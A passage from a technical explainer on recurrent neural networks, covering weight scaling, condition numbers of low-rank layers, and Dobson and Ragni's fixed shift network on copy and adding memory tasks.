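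Hawes and Nolan also tried the opposite change, multiplying all recurrent weights by 1.1. This raises the spectral norm by 10% without changing the normalised decay curve. The reward fell to 12.8%, and the activity moved far outside its usual range. A lower norm would not necessarily have been better, because a network that remembers its position must preserve it from one step to the next, and multiplying the weights by 0.9 would probably make the position fade.

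These experiments show what the trained networks depend on, but other networks might solve the task without it. The weights adapted to one another during training, so a sudden cut removes directions that the remaining ones depend on. A network with rank 5 from the start can learn to correct errors with the directions it has, as the low-rank game agents may have done. Training such networks on the track and then halving the speeds would show whether low rank itself harms generalisation or only cutting after training does.

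### Ill-conditioning in low-rank layers

For layers without recurrence, low rank raises a related concern about *ill-conditioning*. The condition number $\kappa$ of a rank-$r$ matrix is its largest singular value divided by its smallest nonzero one, $\sigma_1/\sigma_r$. If a signal $h$ and an error $e$ both lie in the $r$ directions that the matrix passes on, then

$$\frac{\|We\|}{\|Wh\|} \leq \kappa\,\frac{\|e\|}{\|h\|}$$

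Equality holds when the error lies along the strongest direction and the signal along the weakest. An orthogonal matrix cut to rank 5 has a condition number of 1, so low rank alone doesn't make a layer ill-conditioned. The halving matrix cut to rank 5 has singular values from 2 down to 0.125 and a condition number of 16. Three such layers in a row could make an error up to 4,096 times larger relative to the signal if their directions lined up in the worst way.

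Faster decay among the remaining directions means a larger condition number. Fast decay still improves robustness if the signal lies along the leading directions and the errors are random. The condition number describes the case where the signal depends on a weak direction and the error lies along a strong one.

Removing the smallest singular values from an existing matrix can only lower its condition number or leave it unchanged. Training a low-rank layer from the start could still raise it if the layer's few nonzero singular values end up very different in size. Keeping them all between 0.9 and 1.1 would prevent this, since the condition number could not exceed about 1.22. Limiting only the spectral norm would not, because the smallest nonzero singular value could still shrink.

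### Keeping old inputs apart

Dobson and Ragni approach the problem from the side of memory. They measure how the hidden state depends on all the inputs so far, using the matrix

$$\left[\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_1} \;\; \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_2} \;\; \cdots \;\; \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}\right]$$

If this matrix has a low stable rank, the inputs from different steps affect the hidden state in nearly the same directions, so they are hard to tell apart. This can happen even when no input fades. Suppose each input is a single number and $W$ is the identity matrix. Every input then adds to the same direction of the hidden state, so after 100 steps the hidden state of a linear network encodes the sum of the inputs but not their separate values.

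Their alternative, a shift network, divides the hidden state into one block of units per time step. Each update moves the contents of every block down by one and places the newest input in the top block. The recurrent matrix performs only this shift and stays fixed during training. In untrained plain and orthogonal networks with 200 units, the stable rank of the input-to-state matrix levelled off far below 200 within 100 steps, while in the shift network it rose steadily.

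Dobson and Ragni then trained all three kinds of network on two standard memory tasks. In the copy task, the network receives ten symbols, waits for 100 or 250 steps and must then reproduce them. In the adding task, it receives 100 or 250 numbers and must add the two that carry a marker. The shift network solved both tasks at both lengths. The orthogonal network nearly solved the shorter copy task but then moved away from the solution, and it did no better than a simple guess in the other three cases. The plain network's training diverged.

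The singular values of the recurrent matrices don't predict this difference. In the 960-unit networks used for the shorter copy task, the orthogonal matrix has 960 singular values of 1, and the shift matrix has 952 of 1 and 8 of 0, so both have a spectral norm of 1 and almost no decay. But the eigenvalues of the orthogonal matrix all have absolute value 1, while those of the shift matrix are all 0, because whatever enters the top block eventually drops out at the bottom.

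Dobson and Ragni did not corrupt the inputs, but the structure allows some predictions. In a linear version where each input is a single number, a constant error of size $q$ over 100 steps adds up to $100q$ if $W$ is the identity matrix. In the shift network, the 100 errors occupy separate blocks, so their combined length is $10q$. An output that depends on only one old input picks up an error of $q$ from that input's block. A network that averages all the blocks gets no such protection, because the average of 100 identical errors is still $q$.

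The drawback is that the shift network's hidden state has to grow with the length of the sequence. The network is in effect a feedforward network that takes the whole sequence as input, much like the finite-window networks that Miller and Hardt describe. A corrupted input also stays in the hidden state for exactly as long as a clean one would, so training has to set the output weights to ignore the corrupted blocks.
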